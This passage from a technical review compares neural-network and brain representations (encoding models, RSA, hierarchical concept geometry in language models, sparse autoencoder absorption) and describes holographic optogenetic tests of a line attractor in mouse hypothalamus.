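where λ sets the penalty on large weights. The model's score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to held-out images. Because the brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same image, this score has a limit below 1, called the noise ceiling, which researchers estimate from repeated presentations. Some add what they know about the brain. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes*, for example, describes weighting AlexNet's activations by the part of the visual field to which each point on the cortex responds.

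Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no such fit. For every pair of images, the researcher measures the distance between the two patterns of brain activity and enters it in a matrix. A second matrix contains the distances between the layer's activations for the same pairs. With 100 images, each matrix covers 4,950 pairs. The score is the correlation between the entries of the two matrices.

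Each method ignores certain differences between systems. Consider a layer with two units and three pictures, A, B and C:

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Second unit multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Activations for B | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Activations for C | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 10) |
| Distances A–B, A–C, B–C | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1, 10, 10.05 |

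Rotation changes what every unit responds to. The first unit originally responds only to B, but after the rotation its activity rises for B and falls for C. The distances are unchanged, so RSA gives the same score. Multiplying one unit's activity by 10 changes the distances, so the RSA score changes too.

Suppose a neuron responds only to C. Regression without a penalty predicts it perfectly from any of the three versions, because changing the weights can undo any invertible linear change to the activations. A penalty limits how well the weights can compensate. Rotation still doesn't affect ridge regression's predictions, but ridge penalizes use of the enlarged unit less, because that unit needs only a small weight. Lasso regression, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, is affected by both rotation and enlargement.

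Encoding models and RSA also treat surplus information differently. If a layer contains everything V1 does and much more, an encoding model can give the extra units zero weight and still predict V1 perfectly. RSA compares the distances between images, which the extra units change, so the same layer could score poorly.

Prince and colleagues object that by ignoring these differences, the methods make assumptions about how a system reads its own activity. RSA assumes that the tuning of individual neurons is irrelevant and that later stages can read the whole population. Encoding models keep each neuron's tuning fixed but freely recombine the tuning of the network's units, as if tuning mattered in the brain but not in the network. Tuning does matter in many image-recognition networks, because their units pass on only positive values. Flipping the sign of a unit's response gives later layers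 an entirely different input, but a regression can compensate by flipping the sign of one weight.

### Do layers match areas?

The best-known finding from these methods is that the layers of image-recognition networks correspond to the stages of the visual system. *STSBench* traces it to Yamins and colleagues (2014), who found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area, well. Later work found that early layers predicted responses in V1, while later layers predicted those in V4 and IT. The review *Representational formats of human memory traces* lists Güçlü and van Gerven, who used fMRI, among those who found the same gradient.

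*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found a similar pattern using RSA to compare eight layers of a network with small patches all over the human cortex. Low layers resembled only patches at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins, while high layers resembled patches further forward. However, the layers' matrices were correlated with one another, so resemblance to one layer is also partial evidence of resemblance to its neighbours.

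Studies often summarise such data by assigning each recording site to the layer that predicts it best, as *Brain2GAN* does for individual electrodes. This makes the gradient easy to see, but it discards how much better that layer predicts the site than other layers do. A site is assigned to layer 5 whether layer 5 predicts it much better than layer 2 or only negligibly better.

The match between network layers and visual areas depends on what the network has learned. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks with the same architecture trained on many tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 neurons was higher than the layer that best predicted V1 neurons. But the same layer was best for both areas in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points,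 so stacking layers isn't enough to produce the match. For several tasks, higher layers predicted neurons about as well as lower layers, which makes the choice of a best layer less meaningful.

The usual way of scoring models does little to test whether their layers match brain areas in order. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. Prince and colleagues object that it allows any layer of any network to count as the best match for a given area. The best layer for V1 might be halfway up one network and the best layer for V4 near the bottom of another, and both networks could still score well. Prince and colleagues cite three exceptions that compare networks with several stages of the hierarchy. One is Nonaka and colleagues' "brain hierarchy score" (2021), which measures how closely a network's hierarchy resembles the brain's. The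 other two give reasons to doubt that layers correspond to areas.

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, reversed the direction of the regression by learning a linear mapping from each brain region to each of several layers of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They used recordings from two human fMRI studies and one macaque study. For images not used to learn the mapping, they replaced the layer's activations with the translated brain activity and let the rest of the network classify the image. If layers and areas corresponded, V1 should have given the best classification in an early layer. In the human data, every region, including V1, worked best in a later layer. Standard classifiers applied directly to the same fMRI data performed at chance, so the network was clearly using the translated signal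 effectively.

This is a stricter test than shared variance, because the network has to use the brain's activity. But the test favors late layers, because translation errors can grow as they pass through the network, and errors introduced at an early layer pass through more of it. The fine detail that early layers depend on is also what fMRI blurs most. So the result is strong evidence that V1 and an early layer can match well statistically without being interchangeable, but weaker evidence that V1 resembles a late layer.

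In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network needs hierarchical representations to predict visual cortex. They trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4 instead of on object recognition. One network had a single branch that predicted all four areas jointly, and the other had several branches. Training on brain data can produce non-hierarchical representations, so the gradient found with object-recognition networks may depend partly on which networks researchers chose to compare.

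Networks trained only on brain responses also predict responses well in higher visual areas. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, they predicted responses in regions selective for faces, bodies, words and places about as well as the best task-trained networks did. Because many different networks can fit the same brain data, the researchers used prediction accuracy only to validate their models. They used other analyses to study what the regions respond to.

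Another difficulty is that simple features persist at later stages. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that stimulus orientation can be decoded throughout the macaque's ventral stream, from V1 to IT. The orientation-responsive voxels in IT were not selective for complex objects, and neither were the orientation-responsive units in the top layers of artificial networks. The researchers suggest that different stages may use orientation for different purposes. Decoding can't test this suggestion, and being able to decode orientation from an area doesn't show that the area is an early one.

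Together, the studies show a shift along the ventral stream in the network features that best predict activity. The shift appears with several recording methods and both ways of comparing networks with brains, but it doesn't establish that each area performs the computation of its matching layer.

### Equal predictions, different units

Even for a single area and a single layer, a good prediction score doesn't show which units matter. Prince and colleagues lesioned AlexNet based on two models of the fusiform face area, a ridge model and a sparse positive (lasso) model. The models predicted about equally well, but the deficits from the two lesions correlated at only 0.149.

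Lesioning the top 1% meant setting 41 of the layer's 4,096 units to zero without retraining the network. The study used the same 1,000 images to choose each model's penalty and to score the model. This slightly inflates both scores but probably has little effect on the comparison between them.

The choice of the top 1% matters more. Ridge regression spreads its weight widely, so 41 units may account for only a small part of its prediction but most of the lasso model's. The two lesions therefore probably removed unequal shares of what the models used. Some of the disagreement could also be noise, since accuracy on a single category depends on a limited number of test pictures. These problems make 0.149 a poor estimate of how much the models differ, but a held-out score still doesn't determine which units are important.

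Prince and colleagues prefer the sparse positive model. Requiring positive weights keeps the units' tuning closer to what the network passes on, and sparsity limits how much the regression can blend units. They hypothesize that these constraints will bring encoding models closer to what each system uses. The sparse lesion impaired categories whose pictures contain faces, which fits this hypothesis, but a real test would need to compare the predicted deficits with those of people or animals whose face area was disrupted.

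### Brain activity before a word

Regularities in the stimulus can also make encoding models misleading. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to natural speech. They predicted brain activity from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after, using the word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The predictions were better than chance well before the word was spoken, and better still for predictable words. Both results looked like signs that the brain activates words before hearing them.

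Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that neighbouring words are related, so a word's embedding contains information about the previous word. Suppose the brain responds only to words it has already heard. If its response to the previous word correlates at 0.3 with that word's embedding, and the embeddings of successive words correlate at 0.2, then in the simplest case that response will correlate with the current word's embedding at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This correlation comes from the relationship between the two words, so it can arise without the brain predicting anything.

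To see whether this could explain the findings, they first replicated them with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 86,000 words. Ridge regressions predicted activity before word onset from GPT-2's contextual embeddings, from fixed GloVe embeddings, and even from random vectors that only identified each word. Word predictability improved these early predictions by 17%, 25% and 46% in the three participants. The effects were small in absolute terms. For the first participant, the correlation rose by 0.004, compared with a peak of 0.150 after word onset.

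The researchers then replaced the brain data with two things that can't predict anything: the fixed embeddings of earlier words, and the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. They used the current word's embedding to predict each one. Both showed the same two signs as the brain data, including when the researchers ran these controls on the speech from Goldstein and colleagues' original study.

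Attempts to remove the dependencies didn't solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues had excluded repeated word pairs, but the early effect still appeared in the speech sounds without those pairs. Schönmann and colleagues also subtracted from each embedding whatever a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding. The embeddings then no longer predicted one another, but they still predicted earlier speech sounds. The subtraction removes only what the two embeddings share. What remains of the embedding for "Holmes" still identifies the word, and because "Sherlock" often comes before it, a regression can learn to predict the sound of "Sherlock" from what remains.

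A second dataset gives some further support. In it, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech designed to reduce acoustic links between neighbouring words. The advantage for predictable words was absent from both the speech sounds and the brain recordings. However, this dataset had less than a tenth as much data per person as the first, so the effect in the brain may have been too weak to detect.

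These results are compatible with the brain predicting words, and Schönmann and colleagues accept the large body of evidence that it does, most of which concerns responses after a word begins. They argue that early encoding can't distinguish prediction by the brain from prediction by the regression, and that decoding upcoming words from brain activity has the same weakness. They suggest counting early encoding as evidence for prediction only if it exceeds what the stimulus alone makes possible. Their MEG data did not pass that test, although they think less noisy recordings from the brain's surface might.

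## Concept hierarchies read from the activations of artificial networks

As with brain activity recorded before a word, a concept hierarchy that researchers find in an artificial network may reflect the data or the method rather than how the network works.

### Probes and syntax trees

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. A linear probe for whether a word is plural learns a weight vector w and a number b, and predicts "plural" when w·h + b is positive, where h is the word's activation vector. If the probe is accurate on new words, the property is linearly decodable. Hewitt notes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that this is only a proxy for whether the model has learned the property. It shows that the model encodes the property in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

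*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that can find a tree, which a yes/no probe can't do. The trees were parse trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links from "was" even though the two words are adjacent. A parse tree isn't a concept hierarchy, since a verb isn't a more general version of its subject, but finding either one poses the same difficulty of recovering a discrete tree from continuous vectors.

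The structural probe learns a matrix B that makes

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j, using sentences that people have already parsed. Squaring the distance makes an exact fit possible. If every link in the tree has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, two words that are k links apart are √k apart by Pythagoras's theorem, so the squared distance is k. To recover the tree, the researchers join the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance (a minimum spanning tree). Distances don't show which end of a link is the parent, so another matrix predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its vector.

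Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT, two early language models, but not for their baselines. One baseline was ELMo's word vectors before the network combines them with context. Because the probe learns from human parses, it might have learned to parse by itself. But it failed on these vectors, so it must rely on something the network adds. In a few example sentences, the subject and verb stayed close together in BERT even with several other nouns between them. The recovered trees had errors, though, and sometimes attached "the" to a verb.

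### Parents and children as vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked how a parent concept and its children should be arranged if a model represents both linearly. They studied only the last step of a language model, which computes a probability for each token y (a word or part of one) in the vocabulary. This probability is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)), where ℓ is the final activation vector and g(y) is the token's vector. They first "whitened" the token vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, and applied the opposite rescaling to the activations so that the model's predictions stayed the same.

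Park and colleagues define a concept as a set of words, and call it a child of another concept if its words are a subset of the other's. Adding the vector for "animal" to the activations should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. This is possible only if every animal word has the same dot product with the "animal" vector, because otherwise the addition would favour some animals over others. Words for other things have a dot product of 0 with it. Park and colleagues scale each vector so that its squared length equals its dot product with its own concept's words.

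From these definitions they prove that a parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. For example, the vectors could be

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1).

Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". Each child is its parent plus a refinement. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" are similar because they share the parent's component, and their cosine here is 0.5. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} forms a triangle with one concept at each corner, and larger categories form higher-dimensional equivalents called polytopes.

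They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each concept had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words. The vector's dot products with the held-out words were close to the predicted value, while those with random words were near 0. After they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the dot products for the held-out words were also near 0.

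They also added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to the model's activations. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs. This intervention adds little to the other results, because the formula for the probabilities makes the change in log-odds equal to a dot product between the added vector and the token vectors, which anyone can calculate without running the model.

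*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counters that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including for categories filled with random objects and for token vectors that had never been trained. The post explains why with an example in which whitening has made the vectors of six words (a, b, c, d, e and f) perpendicular, each with length 1. Suppose we invent a category containing the first three words and a subcategory containing only the first. Under Park and colleagues' scaling, the category's vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the subcategory's is a. The category's vector has a dot product of 1/3 with a and also 1/3 with itself, so it is perpendicular to the difference between the two, and the theorem holds even though the hierarchy is arbitrary.

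Gemma-2B represents its 256,000 tokens as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. But two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so many of the token vectors are nearly perpendicular.

Park replied that the original experiments lacked baselines and that a new version of the paper included them. With a randomly chosen concept in place of the real parent, the cosine was far from 0, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But shuffling the token vectors left the right angles intact, which supports part of the objection. If the child's words are a subset of the parent's, the right angle appears whatever the words mean. The researchers then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the child's words were no longer a subset. The shuffled vectors lost the right angle, with a cosine around −0.2, and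 the real vectors kept it. Park also disputed one of the post's examples, in which "sadness" seemed perpendicular to the difference between "sadness" and "joy". The post had not estimated a vector for "joy", and when Park estimated one, the cosine was 0.68.

In the six-word example, if b is left out when we estimate the category's vector, b has a dot product of 0 with that vector, and the right angle with a subcategory containing b is lost. In the real model, an animal word left out of the estimate still has roughly the right dot product with "animal". The right angles that survive the split are therefore mostly further evidence that the concept vectors generalise to new words, which the held-out test had already shown. This generalisation is a finding about how the vocabulary is organised, but the right angles are much less surprising than they first seem.

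The results above concern the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to intermediate layers and to names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth", an instance of "baseball player". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to which words appear together in text.

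### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and Park and colleagues' vectors need a list of concepts to start from. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for the concepts themselves. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the latents' activations f, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = σ(Wₑ(x − b)) and x̂ = W_d f + b.

The function σ replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, usually fixed at length 1. Training minimizes

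‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes the summed activation. In a common variant, the top-k SAE, the encoder keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to 0, so it can do without the penalty. A dictionary might have 6,144 latents for activations of 768 numbers, with 64 latents active at a time.

This objective has no term for hierarchy, and it leads to two well-known problems. One is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. For example, a small dictionary might have a latent for dogs, while a larger one has separate latents for corgis and greyhounds. The narrow latents may all be accurate, but the larger dictionary then has no latent for dogs in general.

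The other problem is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's job. Let p be the direction for "animal" and c the direction for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The network represents a dog as p + c and an animal with no special features as p. Two dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly:

| | Latents along p and c | Latents along p and (p + c)/√2 |
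|---|---|---|
| Activations for the plain animal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations for the dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Summed activation for the dog | 2 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty for dogs is about 30% lower with the right-hand dictionary, so training favors switching the parent latent off for them. The encoder can easily do this by using the direction p − c for the "animal" latent, which gives an activation of 1 for the plain animal and 0 for the dog. Training a top-k SAE favors a similar solution, because coding the dog with one latent instead of two leaves one more of the k active latents for something else.

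The result is a latent that seems to represent "animal" but doesn't activate for dogs. Someone who labelled it from its strongest examples would probably not notice. Reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is zero for both dictionaries. Only the sparsity penalty differs, and it is lower for the dictionary that breaks the hierarchy.

### Designs that build in a hierarchy

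Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct each input several times. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues, the first reconstruction uses only a small group of latents, the next uses a larger group that includes the first, and the last uses the whole dictionary. This discourages absorption. Suppose the small group contains the latent for p but nothing specific to dogs. When the input is a dog, the squared error of the small group's reconstruction is 2 if that latent stays off and 1 if it comes on. Training therefore favors a parent latent that responds to dogs, and a latent added in a larger group can supply c.

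Zaigrajew and colleagues' version instead nests the sets of active latents. It reconstructs the input from the 64 strongest latents, then from the 128 strongest, and so on. In the larger sets, a general latent and a specific one can be active together.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE's architecture. In its hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that parent latent is active and adds at most one child. The design follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a refinement. The loss includes a small extra penalty on what the parents fail to reconstruct without their children, so that the parents do more than switch the children on. Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE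 on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B processing Wikipedia text, and it reconstructed the activations better than a standard top-k SAE. One parent latent responded to marriage and had children for divorce and engagement.

Costa and colleagues developed a matching-pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time. It subtracts each latent's contribution from the input and picks the next latent to match what is left. General concepts could come first, followed by their refinements. But the subtraction leaves nothing along the chosen latent's direction, so a second latent with a similar direction has little left to match. A parent and a child that point in similar directions are therefore seldom active together.

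*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate like H-SAE's with reconstruction in stages like Matryoshka's. It sorts latents into levels and assigns each one a parent at a lower-numbered level, or an imaginary root. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from level 1 alone, from levels 1 and 2 together, and so on, which pushes the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. During training, a child that has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens moves to a new parent, and the parents with the largest accumulated error receive more of these children.

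Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAE finds many more coherent parent–child pairs than earlier designs and does about as well or better on splitting and absorption. They judge pairs by the two properties that Tree SAE's architecture and loss enforce, so the comparison of pairs favours their design.

### Drawing the graph

Apart from H-SAE and Tree SAE, these designs don't produce an explicit hierarchy, so researchers must build one afterwards from the latents' activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from Wittenmayer and colleagues that measures how much of a possible child's activation occurs while a possible parent is active. Suppose a "dog" latent has activations of 5, 3 and 2 on three images and zero on the rest. If the "animal" latent is active on only the first two of these, the score is (5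 + 3)/10 = 0.8. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the hierarchy would have no link from "animal" to "dog".

The researchers ignore latents active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because their scores are unreliable. They also remove very small groups, and any latent with so many children that it is probably just active most of the time. Finally, they delete direct links that a longer path already covers, such as "animal" to "hen" when "animal" leads to "bird" and "bird" leads to "hen".

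Absorption can remove links from the graph. If the "animal" feature does not activate for any dog, the score is 0 and the graph omits the pair. The worst cases of absorption therefore appear only as missing links, and the remaining links give too favorable a picture of the dictionary as a whole.

The test can also make the opposite error and pass unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues found a latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet had many narrower latents as apparent children. Another latent responded mainly to times, such as "weekdays" and "morning". One of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words too. Cao and colleagues propose a further check, which trains a linear probe to detect when the child is active, treats the probe's weights as the true direction of the child's concept,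 and requires the directions of both parent and child to resemble it. The political latent scored poorly, while two real refinements of the time latent scored well.

### How good are the hierarchies?

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a concept hierarchy and a score for each:

| Requirement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a latent are |
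| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a child's images are more alike than its parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the typical images of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has an active child |
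| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child |

They tested six types of SAE on images: a standard top-k SAE, both Matryoshka versions, H-SAE, a matching-pursuit SAE and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. They didn't test Tree SAE. The activations came from three models. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that accepts images.

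Most of the graphs had essentially two levels. For CLIP, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

| Type of SAE | Latents in the graph | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

About a third of the standard SAE's latents fitted into a graph, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity, although nothing in its training encouraged a hierarchy. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph for CLIP because too few of its latents were active together. A different way of drawing links produced one, but the child latents were usually less specific than their parents.

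Only the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE had many latents below the second level, and some of that depth may come from duplicate latents. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its latents were active together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either. Latents became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, then stayed about equally specific at deeper levels.

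H-SAE's abstractness score was close to 0, when random scores would give about 0.5. Read literally, this means its children were nearly always more general than their parents, but the score treats a latent as general if its images are varied, and a meaningless latent's images are varied too. When Grandien and colleagues looked at the images, they found that meaningless latents were the main problem. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to it and sometimes no recognisable theme. H-SAE's children were always active only with their parents, but the architecture guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the pairs make sense. The result doesn't directly contradict Muchane and colleagues' findings, which came from text, but it shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce a meaningful hierarchy.

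Every type that produced a graph for CLIP also showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The parent stays on, but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. The earlier example can be adjusted to show how this might happen. Suppose the "dog" latent's direction is 60° from p, so it contains some of p and most of c. The input is p + s·c, where s is how doglike the image is. For an exact reconstruction, the activations have to be:

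| How doglike the image is (s) | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.15 |

The more obviously the picture shows a dog, the less the "animal" latent responds. The summed activation at s = 1 is 1.58, still less than the 2 needed without absorption, so the sparsity penalty also favors partial absorption. In the real SAEs, the correlation between parent and child was positive on average, but it was negative for many groups in every type of SAE. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

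A child concept can sometimes be stronger than its parent for good reason. For example, one graph placed eggs under chickens, but a model can reasonably assign higher confidence to a picture showing an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken. Grandien and colleagues therefore interpret the dominance and correlation scores as averages and don't expect every image to fit them.

All seven scores are observational. For CLIP and DINOv2, the SAEs take the encoder's final representation of the whole image as input, so there are no later encoder layers that an edit to a parent latent or its children could affect.

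The links can also come from the encoder's training data. In one CLIP graph, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The pictures have little in common, but CLIP learned from captions, and English uses the word "pool" for both swimming pools and billiards.

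## Stimulating and silencing neurons to test structure found in recordings

CLIP may have linked swimming pools with billiards because of the captions it was trained on, and a pattern in a brain area's activity may likewise come from the area's inputs. Neuroscientists can test for this by changing that activity, but how much they learn depends on how precisely they can choose what to change.

### Methods of intervention

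The oldest method is the lesion, which permanently damages a region. Drugs such as muscimol silence a region temporarily. Both affect all kinds of neurons in the region, regardless of function. Electrical stimulation, which passes current through an electrode, is also imprecise. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) notes that it often activates fibres passing the electrode, so its effects may arise far from the stimulated site. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil outside the head to induce currents in the cortex. Researchers can use it on healthy volunteers, but it affects a large patch of tissue.

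In optogenetics, researchers make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that light excites or silences them. Ordinary one-photon optogenetics can target a genetic type of cell, but it can't readily pick out the cells of that type that respond to, say, vertical edges. Two-photon holographic stimulation can target those cells by shaping laser light into several small spots, each aimed at one neuron, while a microscope records activity from the same tissue. The experimenter can therefore record first, fit a model, and then stimulate neurons chosen for their role in the model.

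*Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) measured the precision of this method by moving the spot away from 15 target cells in steps of 10 micrometres. The cells' responses fell off quickly, which suggests a precision of about 15 micrometres, roughly the width of a cell. Some light still reaches neighbouring neurons. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* (2026) partly corrects for this by measuring how sensitive each neuron is to light aimed near it, then adjusting the spots to reduce their effect on neighbours. Even well-aimed stimulation can be hard to interpret, because its effect on behaviour may fade over repeated trials or reverse when the animal is in a different state (*A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, 2025).

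### Models of population dynamics

Many of the structures that neuroscientists now test this way are patterns in how the activity of a population changes over time. The simplest model of such change is a linear dynamical system, which Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, write as

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t) + d.

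Here y lists the activity of the recorded neurons, and x is the state of the population, usually a much shorter list of numbers. The matrix C specifies how each neuron's activity depends on the state, and d is a constant offset. The matrix A determines where the state would go next without input, and B determines how inputs u from elsewhere change that.

We can picture A as a flow field, with an arrow at each possible state showing where the population will go from there. If all the arrows lead to one state, that state is a point attractor. In a line attractor, the arrows lead to a line and almost vanish along it, so the population stays wherever an input leaves it. Its position on the line can store a quantity, such as how many rewards an animal has recently received.

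Unlike a linear model, which has the same dynamics matrix A everywhere, a recurrent switching linear dynamical system (rSLDS) has several and uses one at a time. The probability of switching to another depends on the current state x, so the model can approximate a curved flow field with several linear pieces.

Shenoy and Kao distinguish interventions that change the neural state, x, from those that change the dynamics, A. A brief pulse of stimulation moves the state, and the experimenter can then watch how it evolves under the existing dynamics. Lesions, drugs and cooling alter the dynamics themselves, which may then differ from those the experimenter wanted to study. Shenoy and Kao also distinguish interventions that keep the state within its usual low-dimensional region, called the manifold, from those that move it outside. Stimulation that ignores the manifold generally moves the state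 outside it.

### What a line attractor predicts

A model with a line attractor can fit recordings well even if the recorded area doesn't contain one. Suppose a one-dimensional state follows x(t + 1) = λx(t) + u(t), and we see it rise to 1 and stay there. It could be that λ = 1 and a single brief input moved the state, which then held its position, or that λ = 0 and another area is sending a constant input of 1. The recordings are identical in the two cases. But if an experimenter adds 1 to the state, it stays at 2 in the first case and returns to 1 at the next step in the second.

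Real line attractors leak, which corresponds to a λ slightly below 1. A push then decays with a time constant of τ = 1/|ln λ| steps, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size. Suppose τ is 100 seconds along the line and 5 seconds off it, and an experimenter gives pushes of size 1 every 20 seconds. The fraction of a push that survives until the next one is e^(−20/100) = 0.82 along the line and e^(−20/5) = 0.02 off it. The effects add up as follows:

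| Displacement left 20 seconds after | Push 1 | Push 2 | Push 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes along the line | 0.82 | 1.49 | 2.04 |
| Pushes off the line | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pushes along the line should therefore accumulate. After a push off the line, the state should return to where it was on the line before the push, whereas with a point attractor it would always return to the same place.

### Reactivating five neurons at a time

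*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested these predictions in the VMHvl, a small part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. Earlier recordings from fighting males had suggested a line attractor there, with position along it tracking the intensity of aggression.

Holographic stimulation requires the mouse's head to be fixed, and a head-fixed mouse can't fight. But many VMHvl neurons also respond when a mouse watches other mice fight. In freely moving mice, the sets of neurons that contributed to the line attractor during fighting and during watching overlapped by about 70%.

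Each head-fixed mouse watched an aggressive male attack intruders. The researchers fitted an rSLDS with a two-dimensional state to the recording and used the model only if it explained at least 70% of the variance in held-out data. One dimension, x₁, was slow and lay along the apparent line attractor, while the other, x₂, was fast and nearly perpendicular to it. The weights in C showed which neurons contributed most to each dimension. After removing the other mice, the researchers stimulated five neurons at a time, all strong contributors to the same dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

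In eight mice, stimulating x₁ neurons raised activity along x₁ a little further with each pulse. The activity decayed slowly between pulses without returning to baseline. It stopped accumulating after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has a limited length. In seven mice, stimulating x₂ neurons produced a brief response along x₂ that faded before the next pulse. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move the state along either one.

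In the most informative experiment, the researchers stimulated x₁ neurons to move the state up the line, then stimulated x₂ neurons to push it off the line. The state returned to its raised position rather than to baseline, as expected if the line has many resting points.

The fight was over and the mice were in darkness, so visual input can't explain the accumulation. It also appeared in x₁ neurons that the researchers hadn't targeted, even after they excluded every cell within 50 micrometres of a target, so slow decay within the stimulated cells can't fully explain it either. When they stimulated x₁ neurons one at a time, other x₁ neurons responded, but x₂ neurons hardly did. About 36% of the influences between pairs of x₁ neurons were stronger than the strongest influence of any x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron.

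The strength of these influences also varied between mice. In mice with stronger influences, activity along the line had decayed more slowly while the animal watched the fight (r² = 0.87), although this correlation comes from only eight mice. The strength didn't predict how quickly the activity had risen (r² = 0.01), so the rise may depend more on inputs from outside the region.

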